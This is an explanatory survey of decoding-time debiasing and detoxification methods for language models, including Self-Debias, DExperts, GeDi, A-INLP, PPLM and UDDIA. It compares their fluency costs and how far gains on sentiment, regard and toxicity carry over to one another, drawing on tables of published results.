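Self-Debias gets the comparison from the model itself. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, run the model twice at each step, once on the ordinary prompt and once with a sentence like "The following text contains a threat" in front. For each word w, the method subtracts the second probability from the first:

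Δ(w) = p(w | prompt) − p(w | prompt with the bad description)

If Δ is zero or positive, the method leaves the word's probability unchanged. If Δ is negative, it multiplies the probability by exp(λΔ), where λ sets the strength. It then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Δ is a difference between probabilities rather than a ratio, and this is the method's weak point. If the bad description raises a common word's probability from 0.10 to 0.14 and λ is 100, the word's weight falls by 98%. A rare slur that goes from 0.001 to 0.005 becomes five times as likely, but its weight falls by only a third. The method therefore penalizes common words most heavily, and these are often the words a sentence needs to be grammatical.

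It can also miss toxicity that the prompt makes nearly inevitable. If a threatening word already has a probability of 0.95, the bad description can raise it by at most 0.05, and with λ at 10 the word would still have a probability of about 0.92 after the correction. This may be why, in one of Schick and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 repeated "I'm going to kill you" both with and without the correction.

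DExperts replaces the two prompts with two extra models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on about 160,000 toxic ones (the anti-expert). The new probability of a word is

p̃(w) ∝ p(w) × ( p⁺(w) / p⁻(w) )^α

where p⁺ comes from the expert and p⁻ from the anti-expert. They set α to 2 for detoxification.

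Their example is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Suppose the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.4 and "his" 0.2, the expert gives them 0.2 and 0.3, and the anti-expert gives them 0.4 and 0.15. The ratio of expert to anti-expert probability is ½ for "her" and 2 for "his", and squaring gives ¼ and 4. Multiplying the original probabilities by these numbers makes "her" an eighth as likely as "his", when it had been twice as likely. Neither word is offensive, so a list of banned words would not have changed their probabilities.

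A ratio of two small numbers can be huge. If the expert gives an odd word a probability of 0.002 and the anti-expert gives it 0.0001, the correction multiplies the word's probability by 400. Liu and colleagues guard against this by first discarding every word outside the original model's nucleus, so the experts can only reweight words that were already plausible. Fluency also depends on the quality of the contrast between the expert and the anti-expert. When they replaced the expert with the original model, perplexity rose to 52.0, compared with 32.4 for the full method.

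GeDi, the earliest of the three, uses one extra model that can write in two modes, such as toxic and non-toxic. In Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, Bayes' rule turns the two modes into a classifier. With c for the wanted class and the sum running over both classes,

P(c | x₁ … x_t) = P(c) Πⱼ P(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁, c) / Σ_c′ P(c′) Πⱼ P(xⱼ | x₁ … xⱼ₋₁, c′)

This gives a class probability for every candidate word after only two runs of the small model. Habits that the two modes share cancel out. A GeDi model trained on film reviews, for example, can make other text more positive without turning it into a film review. The new probabilities are

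p̃(w) ∝ p(w) × P(c | text so far, w)^ω

GeDi multiplies each candidate word's probability by its class probability raised to the power ω. When ω is 1, this has the same form as exact conditioning, but GeDi's classifier scores the text so far, whereas exact conditioning uses the probability that the finished text will belong to the class. GeDi also sets ω above 1 to steer more strongly. If ω were 10, a word with a class probability of 0.9 would be weighted 357 times as heavily as a word with 0.5, even though 0.5 only means that the classifier favors neither class.

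GeDi then filters the candidates. It ranks them by class probability and keeps the fewest top-ranked words whose new probabilities add up to a set share, plus any word with a high enough class probability. This can remove a likely word with a middling class score but keep an unlikely word with a high one. DExperts first selects candidates using the original model's probabilities, which probably explains much of why its text is less surprising.

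### Editing the vectors behind the probabilities

The other two methods change the numbers from which the model computes its probabilities. Liang and colleagues call theirs A-INLP, short for autoregressive iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear classifier to predict gender or religion from the context vector f(c), then project f(c) so that the direction the classifier used disappears. After several rounds of this, with P for the combined projection, the debiased probabilities are

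p̂(w | c) = exp(e(w) · P f(c)) / Σᵥ exp(e(v) · P f(c))

The final output is a weighted average, α p̂ + (1 − α) p.

The direction for gender may also carry other information. Suppose the context vector after "The man performing surgery is a" is (1, 2), where the first coordinate represents gender and the second represents medicine. A classifier that had isolated gender would use the direction (1, 0), and the projection would leave (0, 2). If surgeons in the training text are mostly men, the classifier may use (0.8, 0.6) instead. The projection then leaves (−0.6, 0.8), which reduces the medical coordinate from 2 to 0.8. As a result, a purely medical word with the vector (0, 1) goes from being 7.4 times as likely as a word with the vector (0, 0) to 2.2 times as likely.

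Liang and colleagues report that a classifier that detects bias well also retains a lot of context, so projection removes context along with bias. Even with the best training data, their classifier was right 88% of the time on simple templates but only 64% of the time on varied real sentences. On StereoSet's religion items, projecting at every step at full strength cut the language modeling score from 88.5 to 82.8 in one setup and to 86.6 in another. Adjusting the projection strength, α, at each step avoided this drop.

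Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, use gradients instead of a fixed projection. Their method, PPLM, works on H, the model's stored activations for the text so far. A small classifier estimates whether the text has the desired attribute a, and PPLM changes the stored activations to raise that estimate:

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

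It takes three to ten such steps for each word, which makes it slow. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.06 for the unmodified model and 0.095 for GeDi.

Following a classifier's gradient raises the classifier's score but may not produce sensible text. Dathathri and colleagues warn that, if unchecked, the text soon becomes improbable under the language model and merely fools the classifier. To limit this, they penalize KL divergence from the original next-word probabilities and mix the original and altered distributions by multiplying powers of them, as LIDAO later did.

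These safeguards did not always preserve fluency. Steering sentiment with one text drawn per prompt lowered human fluency ratings from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5, although perplexity hardly changed (42.1 to 41.8). Drawing several texts, discarding the repetitive ones and keeping the one with the best attribute score raised the fluency rating to 3.29.

### Corrections that ignore what the sentence needs

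The formulas for A-INLP and Self-Debias both take the preceding text into account, but not how necessary a particular word is to the sentence. Yang and colleagues blame the methods' lost fluency on corrections that ignore context, which is therefore not quite right if taken literally.

The same penalty damages fluency more when the penalized word was more likely. If a penalty divides the weight of a word with a probability of 0.1 by ten, the other words become 1.1 times as likely, and few readers would notice. If the word had a probability of 0.9 because little else fit the sentence, the others become 5.3 times as likely, and most of them fit badly.

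A-INLP can intervene most strongly where a gendered word belongs. At each step, it sets the debiasing strength α according to how many of the likely next words lean towards one group. Its automatically generated list of such words for women includes "pregnant" as well as "sassy" and "diva". "Pregnant" is an obvious continuation of "The test showed that she was", so α goes up and the projection removes the information that the subject is a woman. The method cannot distinguish this factual association from a stereotype such as "sassy".

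### How one odd word leads to another

A language model predicts each word from the text so far, including the words it has already generated. An awkward word therefore reads badly and also makes later predictions less reliable, because it creates a context that rarely occurs in natural text. The debiasing method then alters those predictions too.

Small risks add up even when one bad word doesn't make the next more likely. If each word has a 3% chance of being bad, 46% of 20-word texts contain at least one bad word. If a bad word raises the chance that the next is bad to 60%, the share of bad words in a long text rises from 3% to 7%. They also come in runs, which are harder to read past than isolated bad words.

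The feedback can also help. Liang and colleagues found that after they corrected the first sensitive word in a text, the rest was much less biased even without further debiasing. This suggests that debiasing briefly at the start could give much of the benefit while leaving most of the predictions alone.

### UDDIA's three safeguards

UDDIA, a method from Yang and colleagues, is designed to alter the model less and to check the result. It adjusts only the network's bias terms, the same constants that LIDAO later adjusted, and freezes all other parameters.

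For reducing social bias, UDDIA intervenes only past a threshold. At each step it measures how far the predicted next-word distribution is from a typically male and from a typically female one. If the two distances are close enough, the prediction stands. Otherwise UDDIA adjusts the bias terms until the difference falls below the threshold. The quantity it minimises is, approximately,

I(X; a) + Σₓ p(x | c) KL( p(a | x, c) ‖ p(a | x) )

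where X is the next word, a the group and c the text so far. The first term measures how much the next word, taken alone, reveals about the group. The second compares what a classifier infers from the word in context with what it infers from the word alone. Yang and colleagues included it so that the correction would fall mainly on words that themselves bring in the group association, and spare words that merely continue the sentence.

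For toxicity, UDDIA uses PPLM's classifier and intervenes at every step. To protect fluency, it checks the perplexity of the whole text after generating it. UDDIA first adjusts the upper half of the layers. If the text's perplexity is above a set limit, it starts again, adjusting fewer layers each time. If no attempt passes, it returns the one with the lowest perplexity.

### The detoxification test

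Yang and colleagues ran UDDIA on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They took the figures for the other methods from Liu and colleagues' DExperts paper, which used the same prompts. Toxicity probability is again the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, and the perplexity scores come from the largest GPT-2.

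| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unmodified | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.03 |
| PPLM (1,000 of the prompts) | 51.8% | 32.6 | 1.40 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.03 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.10 |
| UDDIA, perplexity limit 40 | 17.2% | 26.9 | 0.59 |
| UDDIA, perplexity limit 30 | 18.9% | 22.6 | 0.70 |

PPLM raised perplexity and barely reduced toxicity. GeDi more than halved the toxicity probability but more than doubled perplexity. DExperts did better than GeDi on both measures. UDDIA with the stricter limit is the only method in the table that lowered both toxicity probability and perplexity. A version that also targeted gender bias reduced toxicity probability to 6.5%, with a perplexity of 22.8.

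UDDIA's low perplexity is less impressive than it looks, because the method rejects high-perplexity texts and restarts generation before evaluation. Rejection could lower the average even if the correction did nothing for fluency. Yang and colleagues' own comparison supports this explanation. Without restarts, adjusting many layers cut toxicity but raised perplexity sharply, while adjusting few layers kept the text fluent but reduced toxicity less. Restarts gave a better combination than any fixed number of layers. This is a real practical gain, but it comes at least partly from choosing among drafts.

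### What readers noticed

Human ratings lead to different conclusions about fluency than perplexity does. In the following table, fluency is rated from 1 to 5, except for Self-Debias, where it is the share of texts that annotators called fluent.

| Method and task | Perplexity, before and after | Human-rated fluency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM, sentiment, one draft | 42.1 → 41.8 | 3.54 → 2.79 |
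| Self-Debias, toxicity, λ = 100 | 17.5 → 21.4 | 83.3% → 87.0% |
| DExperts, toxicity | 25.5 → 32.4 | 3.86 → 3.71 |
| UDDIA, toxicity | 25.5 → 22.6 or 26.9 | 3.86 → 3.77 |
| A-INLP, social bias | 11.4 → 18.4 | 4.03 → 2.03 |
| UDDIA, social bias | 11.4 → 12.7 | 4.03 → 3.82 |

Human readers found UDDIA's text slightly less fluent than the original model's, whether its perplexity rose or fell. So its lower perplexity in the detoxification test doesn't show that it improved the writing. Readers also barely noticed DExperts' seven-point increase in perplexity. In Liu and colleagues' own test, people who compared pairs of texts found DExperts as fluent as GPT-2.

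The two columns in the Self-Debias row seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Perplexity measures how poorly the modified model predicts human-written Wikipedia text, while the annotators read text the model generated. The prompts also reliably lead to toxic text, and on these the unmodified GPT-2 sometimes kept repeating the same abuse. Breaking such a loop would make the text more fluent as well as less toxic.

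GeDi's results also depend on how each word is chosen. Krause and colleagues always took the most probable word, with a penalty on repetition, and annotators rated GeDi's text higher than GPT-2's for linguistic quality (3.44 compared with 3.23 out of 4). Liu and colleagues sampled at random, which makes odd words that GeDi has promoted more likely to appear.

A-INLP had the worst fluency result, and studies disagree most sharply about it. Yang and colleagues had three annotators rate 200 texts from each model. A-INLP cut rated bias from 3.60 to 3.04, where 5 is the most biased, but it halved fluency, and the annotators saw many malformed sentences. UDDIA reached a bias rating of 2.88 and lost only 0.21 points of fluency. Liang and colleagues, who developed A-INLP, had earlier tested it on prompts about religion and found that clarity hardly changed, from 4.97 to 4.93.

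Each team's ratings favour its own method, which is a reason for some caution about both. Still, the two results may be compatible. In Liang and colleagues' test, the fairness rating rose only from 3.93 to 4.00, so A-INLP may have done little damage because it changed little. Yang and colleagues also suspect that A-INLP's projection works poorly on unfamiliar prompts, which fits the classifier's 64% accuracy on varied sentences. Removing a direction that only partly represents the group can't cleanly reduce the mutual information I(X; a).

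### Turning up the strength

All of these methods except the trigger have a strength setting, and changing it traces a curve of bias or toxicity against fluency. Schick and colleagues' figures for the largest GPT-2 show a typical curve. The second column is the average share of texts with an undesirable attribute, such as toxicity, threats or profanity.

| λ | Texts with an undesirable attribute | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Added perplexity per percentage point removed |
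|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 39.4% | 17.5 | – |
| 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 | 0.69 |

The first ten points reduce fluency almost not at all, and the last three reduce it about 70 times as much per point. This is roughly what we would expect if the fluency loss from a small change in the output distribution grows with the square of the change's size. In A-INLP's curves, too, raising α from zero often improves fairness a lot at first with little loss in performance, while full projection gives the fairest output but the worst language modeling.

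The curves also make comparisons between methods fairer, because any method can look fluent when applied weakly. Yang and colleagues varied DExperts' α from 1.0 to 2.2 and UDDIA's perplexity limit from 25 to 50. UDDIA removed more toxicity when perplexity had to stay below 27. DExperts reached the lowest toxicity of the methods compared, but only at a higher perplexity.

Stronger debiasing doesn't always reduce bias further. In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) used the DExperts formula to reduce social bias and tried values of α from 0 to 5. The stereotype score was closest to its ideal of 50 when α was 1, while the distance between next-word distributions for different groups was smallest when α was 3. Language modeling got worse as α increased, so raising α above 3 worsened both bias measures as well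 as fluency. They chose an α of 1.

### From GPT-2 to newer models

Tong and colleagues also tested the approach on a newer model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. They steered it using an expert and an anti-expert made from the 1-billion-parameter version. Training each on several hundred sentences from Reddit took about five minutes. Much as with GPT-2, bias fell on several measures, but language modeling was generally best with no debiasing. Fine-tuning the larger model directly preserved language modeling slightly better than steering did, which they attribute to the small experts' weaker predictions.

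The small datasets may also teach the expert unwanted associations. One of the sentences meant to teach it to avoid stereotypes is "the programming lady is probably cute and really nice". An expert trained on this may learn to link women with being cute as well as with programming, and DExperts' formula passes both associations on to the large model.

Self-Debias should benefit more from newer models, because it relies on the model's own ability to recognise bad text. Schick and colleagues found that this ability grew with model size. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance at identifying toxic and otherwise undesirable text, the largest was right 73% of the time, and T5 with 11 billion parameters reached 87%. Better recognition should mean fewer penalties on harmless words, though the formula would still tend to penalise common words most.

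Whether projection works depends on whether a bias lies along a single direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined this in reward models, which score text during training. In one model, a classifier separated long from short answers using the model's activations with a score of 0.996, where 0.5 is chance. Removing one direction lowered the score to 0.509. More complex biases did not follow this pattern. The paper treats weak separation before removal as one sign that a bias does not lie along a single direction. A-INLP's classifier, which was 64% accurate on natural sentences, seems to be an example. If so, training the projection better would not be enough to fix the method, because no single direction would contain the bias and nothing else.

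## Does a gain on sentiment, regard or toxicity carry over to the other two?

Most methods that alter next-word probabilities follow a single signal, such as a toxicity classifier or a list of gendered words, so a gain on one measure may not carry over to the others. In tests on GPT-2 and other models from before 2025, sentiment, regard and toxicity often changed by very different amounts, and sometimes in opposite directions. But several of the reported reversals are small enough to be chance, and others depend on how the researchers counted.

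### Three gaps in the same texts

Yang and colleagues compared four methods for reducing gender bias in GPT-2 and scored the output for sentiment, regard and toxicity. The table shows the gap in each score between texts generated from prompts about men and those from prompts about women, averaged over two prompt sets, one of simple templates and one of more varied real sentences.

| Method | Regard gap | Sentiment gap | Toxicity gap | Perplexity |
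|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unmodified | 3.74 | 2.84 | 1.02 | 11.4 |
| Trigger | 3.01 | 2.71 | 0.94 | 10.6 |
| Self-Debias | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.17 | 18.6 |
| A-INLP | 3.61 | 1.77 | 0.41 | 18.4 |
| UDDIA | 2.28 | 1.45 | 0.89 | 12.7 |

A-INLP cut the toxicity gap by 60% and the sentiment gap by 38%, but the regard gap by only 3%. It ranked first of the four methods on toxicity and last on regard. This may be because A-INLP removes information about the group from the choice of words. Sentiment and toxicity scores depend heavily on individual words, while regard also depends on whom the words describe.

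Only UDDIA narrowed all three gaps by a sizeable amount. Self-Debias narrowed the regard gap by 24% and the sentiment gap by 20%, but its toxicity gap grew from 1.02 to 1.17. Yang and colleagues give no margin of error for this small increase. The trigger search, which rewards good regard, narrowed the regard gap by 20% but the sentiment gap by only 5% and the toxicity gap by 8%.

The trigger and Self-Debias also made the model's next-word probabilities for men and women differ more, even though the finished texts about them scored more alike. Yang and colleagues measured this difference, which they call local bias, with the Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It rose from 15.2 to 21.0 with the trigger and to 21.2 with Self-Debias.

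A combined score hides most of these differences. Yang and colleagues take the root mean square of the three gaps, which is 2.21 for Self-Debias and 2.33 for A-INLP. The two methods look almost equally good on this score, although Self-Debias did little to reduce the regard gap and A-INLP did not reduce the toxicity gap.

### Harder prompts

For a second test, Yang and colleagues took 175 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that contain a gendered word and paired each with a copy that had the word swapped. They used the large GPT-2 and included methods that target toxicity. The level here is toxicity probability, and both gaps are in percentage points.

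| Method | Toxicity probability | Toxicity gap | Regard gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unmodified | 71.4% | 20.6 | 0.81 | 24.6 |
| PPLM | 70.9% | 27.4 | 0.73 | 35.0 |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 20.0 | 0.87 | 30.8 |
| Trigger | 40.9% | 24.6 | 0.25 | 33.1 |
| Self-Debias | 60.0% | 29.7 | 0.85 | 28.1 |
| A-INLP | 36.0% | 35.4 | 0.40 | 87.0 |
| UDDIA, toxicity only | 28.3% | 24.6 | 1.14 | 22.8 |
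| UDDIA, gender bias only | 40.0% | 30.9 | 0.56 | 22.7 |
| UDDIA, both | 10.0% | 15.4 | 0.24 | 22.7 |

Every method lowered toxicity, but six of the eight widened the toxicity gap. A-INLP, which had more than halved that gap in the first test, raised it from 20.6 to 35.4 on these prompts, and its perplexity reached 87. A gain on one set of prompts can therefore fail to carry over to another, even on the same measure.

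Yang and colleagues conclude that detoxifying a model can make its social bias worse, but for DExperts the evidence on regard is weak. DExperts cut toxicity probability by more than 50 percentage points, while the regard gap rose from 0.81 to 0.87. If each prompt had 25 continuations, as in their main detoxification test, there were 4,375 texts for each gender. With a negative-regard rate of around 30%, chance alone would typically move the difference between two such samples by about one point, which is more than the observed rise. Still, the very large gain on toxicity brought no visible gain on regard.

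The published toxicity gaps all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 175, so they are probably the share of pairs in which only one of the two prompts led to a toxic continuation. If so, the gap can't be large when few prompts lead to toxic text. When UDDIA targeted both problems, 35 of the 350 prompts led to toxic text, so at most 35 pairs (20%) could differ, and 27 (15.4%) did. UDDIA's small gap therefore comes mainly from its low toxicity, because when one version of a prompt still produced toxic text, the other usually didn't.

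The same arithmetic can make a gap grow. If 71% of prompts are toxic, at most 57% of pairs can differ, but if 36% are toxic, up to 72% can. Some of A-INLP's wider gap may come from this higher limit rather than from worse treatment of one gender.

### Better averages, wider gaps

Liu and colleagues tested LIDAO on the same 175 pairs. They used the large GPT-2 and two models with seven billion weights, OPT (released by Meta in 2022) and Falcon (a 2023 model with additional training to follow instructions). They measured each method on the property it targeted, so these results can't show whether a gain on one measure carries over to another. They do show how often the level and the group gap fail to change together.

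In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, the level improved in 38 of the 40 results. The gap widened in 14 of the 40, and the level improved in all 14. The table shows some of them. Higher scores are better for sentiment and regard, and lower scores are better for toxicity. The regard level is the share of texts that do not present their subject negatively. Liu and colleagues multiplied the gaps by 100.

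| Model, method and target | Level | Gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GeDi, sentiment | 0.36 → 0.64 | 4.41 → 4.99 | 22 → 48 |
| GPT-2, PPLM, regard | 0.71 → 0.73 | 3.89 → 8.74 | 22 → 36 |
| OPT, UDDIA, sentiment | 0.33 → 0.39 | 0.98 → 5.40 | 24 → 63 |
| Falcon, PPLM, toxicity | 0.15 → 0.13 | 12.64 → 21.79 | 27 → 58 |
| OPT, eLIDAO, toxicity | 0.19 → 0.15 | 0.78 → 9.10 | 24 → 36 |
| Falcon, eLIDAO, regard | 0.65 → 0.75 | 2.83 → 7.61 | 27 → 38 |

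GeDi made GPT-2's texts much more positive and more than doubled their perplexity, but it did not narrow the gap between texts about men and texts about women. The gap grew by 0.58, though this may be due to chance. With at most 1,750 texts for each gender and the spread that Liu and colleagues report, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about 1.5.

In the main comparison, LIDAO narrowed eight of nine gaps, all except toxicity on GPT-2. eLIDAO, the version for prompts that already name a group, widened three. But this comparison assigns each text to a gender using only the gendered words the model wrote. Liu and colleagues also ran the analysis with the prompt included, which is closer to how a reader would see the text. LIDAO then widened six of the nine gaps, including the regard gap on OPT, which rose from 4.53 to 9.09. eLIDAO's gaps were smaller than LIDAO's in all nine cases,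 but three were still wider than in the unmodified models. This fits the weakness in LIDAO's theorem, which gives no guarantee when the prompt already determines the group.

Other results also depend on the grouping. UDDIA widens OPT's sentiment gap from 0.98 to 5.40 with one grouping, but only from 1.04 to 1.07 with the other. Falcon's toxicity gap before any debiasing is 12.64 with one grouping and 0.79 with the other.

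Toxicity gaps are this unstable because Liu and colleagues compare the highest toxicity score in each group. Several gaps, such as 11.74 for UDDIA on GPT-2, are identical to two decimal places on both groupings, although the groupings contain different texts. This suggests that each gap is the difference between the scores of two texts, the most toxic one about each gender. PPLM widened Falcon's gap on both groupings, but a single extreme text could have caused the increase.

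DExperts barely changed GPT-2's average toxicity (0.16 to 0.15), but Yang and colleagues found that it greatly reduced toxicity probability on the same prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the prompts differ too much from the comments used to train its two helper models. However, the DExperts texts for sentiment and for toxicity have the same perplexity, 16.00, so the two results may come from one set of texts, and I would be wary of either figure.

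### Measures can rank models differently

The three unmodified models allow a direct comparison of the measures because no debiasing method was targeting any of them. In the main analysis, Falcon had the highest average sentiment (0.41) but the lowest share of texts with non-negative regard (0.65). Liu and colleagues take this to confirm that sentiment is an incomplete measure of how a model presents people. With the prompt included, however, Falcon had the highest share of texts with non-negative regard, at 0.70 compared with 0.69 for each of the other two.

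OPT is a stronger example. On both groupings, it had the smallest gaps in sentiment and toxicity but the largest gap in regard. A developer who tested only sentiment and toxicity would have picked the model that did worst on regard.

### ROBBIE's wider comparison

*ROBBIE* tested three methods on groups beyond men and women. The experiments used the largest GPT-2 and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion weights. They measured toxicity and negative regard but not sentiment.

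ROBBIE's bias score is the percentage of groups for which the rate of negative texts may exceed the overall rate. A group counts if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is above the overall rate. The ideal score is zero. Each table cell gives the rate of negative texts, then the bias score in brackets. ToxiGen and BOLD are sets of prompts. The regard templates are sentence openings like "The woman worked as", and HolisticBiasR puts hundreds of other identity terms into the same templates.

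| Model and method | BOLD, toxic | ToxiGen, toxic | Regard templates, negative | HolisticBiasR, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.35% (72) | 11.9% (71) | 25.1% (67) | 18.5% (67) |
| with instructions | 0.64% (72) | 12.2% (71) | 20.3% (83) | 18.4% (69) |
| with Self-Debias | 0.10% (44) | 6.3% (64) | 18.5% (67) | 13.9% (64) |
| with a trigger | 0.46% (68) | 17.2% (57) | 18.2% (50) | 20.1% (61) |
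| BlenderBot 3 | 0.57% (72) | 19.3% (64) | 34.6% (50) | 29.7% (79) |
| with instructions | 0.40% (60) | 17.7% (79) | 20.0% (67) | 19.5% (72) |
| with Self-Debias | 1.60% (88) | 17.9% (71) | 33.1% (50) | 33.0% (95) |

Self-Debias on GPT-2 is the best example of a gain carrying over. It lowered both toxicity and negative regard on every set of prompts, by 46% on average. On BlenderBot 3, it had little effect on average and raised some rates, while instructions lowered the rates by 28% on average. ROBBIE attributes this to the larger model being better at adjusting its output to a prompt and harder to steer by reweighting tokens.

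The trigger cut negative regard on the original templates from 25.1% to 18.2%, but it raised toxicity on ToxiGen from 11.9% to 17.2%. Even for regard, the gain didn't extend to other groups in the same templates, where the rate of negative regard rose slightly. Yet bias scores fell on both ToxiGen and HolisticBiasR, so more of the groups were now close to a worse overall rate.

Some of the bias scores deserve less weight than others. The regard templates cover only six groups, so each group accounts for 17 points, and the increase from 50 to 67 on BlenderBot 3 reflects one more group crossing the threshold. Because Self-Debias was slow on BlenderBot 3, ROBBIE used a random tenth of the prompts in some datasets. Smaller samples have wider confidence intervals, which put more groups over the threshold even if the model treats them no worse. That may explain part of the increase from 79 to 95.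 Despite these increases, human raters found signs that every method ROBBIE tried on BlenderBot 3 could reduce bias.

### How much is measurement error?

In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) kept the model fixed and varied the test. They took 20 continuations of each prompt and divided one group's average score by another's, so a ratio of 1 means no difference between the averages.

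The gender bias measured in GPT-2's continuations of BOLD prompts could be large or almost absent, depending on the metric and the length of the text. Texts about women were 1.07 times as toxic as texts about men with 10 new tokens and 1.43 times as toxic with 50. Regard for women relative to men fell slowly as the texts got longer, and the sentiment ratio hardly changed.

Two toxicity classifiers can disagree with each other more than either disagrees with a measure of regard. In four settings using GPT-3's continuations of BOLD prompts, Detoxify, an open classifier, gave toxicity ratios between 1.60 and 1.83. Perspective gave ratios between 0.83 and 0.85, which reverses the direction of the bias. The regard ratios were between 1.01 and 1.04.

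Ratios exaggerate differences when toxicity is rare. Texts about Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as texts about Hinduism at 10 tokens, and 3.8 times as toxic at 40. Some texts also score as toxic without disparaging the group in question. One of Akyürek and colleagues' examples describes a woman who is the victim of a crime, and Detoxify gives it a toxicity of 0.98.

The number of continuations also matters, because many tests keep only the worst. Akyürek and colleagues found a ratio of 1.32 between Hispanic and Latino Americans and European Americans when they compared the single most toxic of 20 continuations, but 1.05 when they used the ten most toxic.

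The gap in toxicity probability between two groups can widen even when the gap in their underlying rates of toxic text narrows. Suppose 20% of a model's texts about group A are toxic and 30% of its texts about group B. With 25 texts per prompt, almost every prompt produces at least one toxic text, and the toxicity probabilities are 99.6% and 99.99%. If a method cuts the underlying rates to 2% and 3%, the toxicity probabilities fall to 40% and 53%. The gap in toxicity probability has then grown from 0.4 points to 14, although the gap in the underlying rates has shrunk from ten points to one.

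Scoring tools can also create gaps between groups by themselves. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports scores for template sentences balanced across groups. Sentiment scores differed moderately between the groups, regard scores differed slightly, and toxicity scores didn't differ. A sentiment gap of a few points may therefore come partly from the classifier.

### Temperature and sampling rules

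The decoding rule can change a bias score even without debiasing. Besides top-k and nucleus sampling, researchers often vary the temperature, a number by which they divide the model's score for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most probable token.

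Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, generated 100 texts per prompt at each decoding setting with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. Changing k in top-k sampling alone moved GPT-2's rate of negative regard for Asian people between 16.5% and 36.8%. GPT-2's sentiment favoured Christians over Muslims when the nucleus sampling threshold was below about 0.65, and Muslims over Christians when it was higher.

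More random sampling generally narrowed the gaps, but for an unwelcome reason:

| Model and change | Negative regard, better-treated group | Negative regard, worse-treated group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, higher temperature | women: 15.6% → 28.1% | men: 26.6% → 32.9% | 11.0 → 4.8 |
| GPT-Neo, higher nucleus threshold | Christians: 14.2% → 34.9% | atheists: 37.6% → 45.5% | 23.4 → 10.6 |

Both groups were treated worse, and the gap between them closed because treatment of the favored group worsened faster. If a debiasing study changed its sampling settings along with its method, its researchers could easily mistake the smaller gap for success. Dhamala and colleagues found that more varied text contained more negative words, and that negative regard and negative sentiment both rose with variety, so the two measures agreed at least on this point.

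In *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation*, Das and Balke (2022) came to the opposite conclusion about the level of toxicity and negative sentiment, which in most cases fell as the temperature rose. They tested six models, including three versions of GPT-3, on prompts about Black and white people. They attribute the drop to randomness bringing in more neutral words, which compete with the biased ones.

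The two studies differ in several ways that might explain this. Dhamala and colleagues cut each text to one sentence, while Das and Balke kept 50 tokens, and the studies set different thresholds for negative sentiment. Das and Balke also used only ten prompts per condition. At a low temperature, 150 continuations of one prompt can be nearly identical, so the score may depend on the most likely continuations of ten prompts. Added randomness will improve the score if those continuations are toxic and worsen it if they are bland.

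The measures differed more clearly under beam search. With wide beams, GPT-2's text was more toxic than under any sampling setting Das and Balke tried, but its negative sentiment did not show the same increase. They suggest that searching for the most probable text brings out the toxic associations the model has learned most strongly, and that sentiment scores miss many of the words that express them.

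Studies of newer models haven't found a general rule for how temperature affects bias either. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026), raising the temperature lowered the bias rate of standard models from 0.51 to 0.43, but also lowered code quality from 0.71 to 0.65. Models with built-in reasoning hardly changed. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no single temperature that minimised bias across four models. In a Nepali test, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed more with biased statements at a higher temperature (0.36 to 0.43), while bias in their own completions did not change linearly. *DIF* (2025) found mostly noise. It is sensible to keep the decoding settings fixed when comparing a model before and after debiasing, and to repeat the comparison at several settings.

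### What is known about newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have debiased a current model during generation and reported its sentiment, regard and toxicity gaps together. Recent evaluations usually cover two of the three. *HALF* (2025) reports sentiment and toxicity for Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and several Llama models, and *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same two measures on compressed models. *AccessEval* (2025) measures disability bias with sentiment, regard and a language model as judge. *Debias It Yourself* compares debiasing methods on newer models, but mainly with multiple-choice questions and sentence probabilities.

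The closest substitute is a comparison of three small Google models by Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*. One of them, VaultGemma, learned under differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much any single example can influence the model. This is a change to training and has a different purpose from debiasing, but the study scores the same texts on all three measures. These are the gaps between texts about Black and white people on BOLD prompts, in percentage points:

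| Model | Regard gap | Sentiment gap | Toxicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 1.01 | 3.09 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 1.80 | 2.80 | 0.49 |
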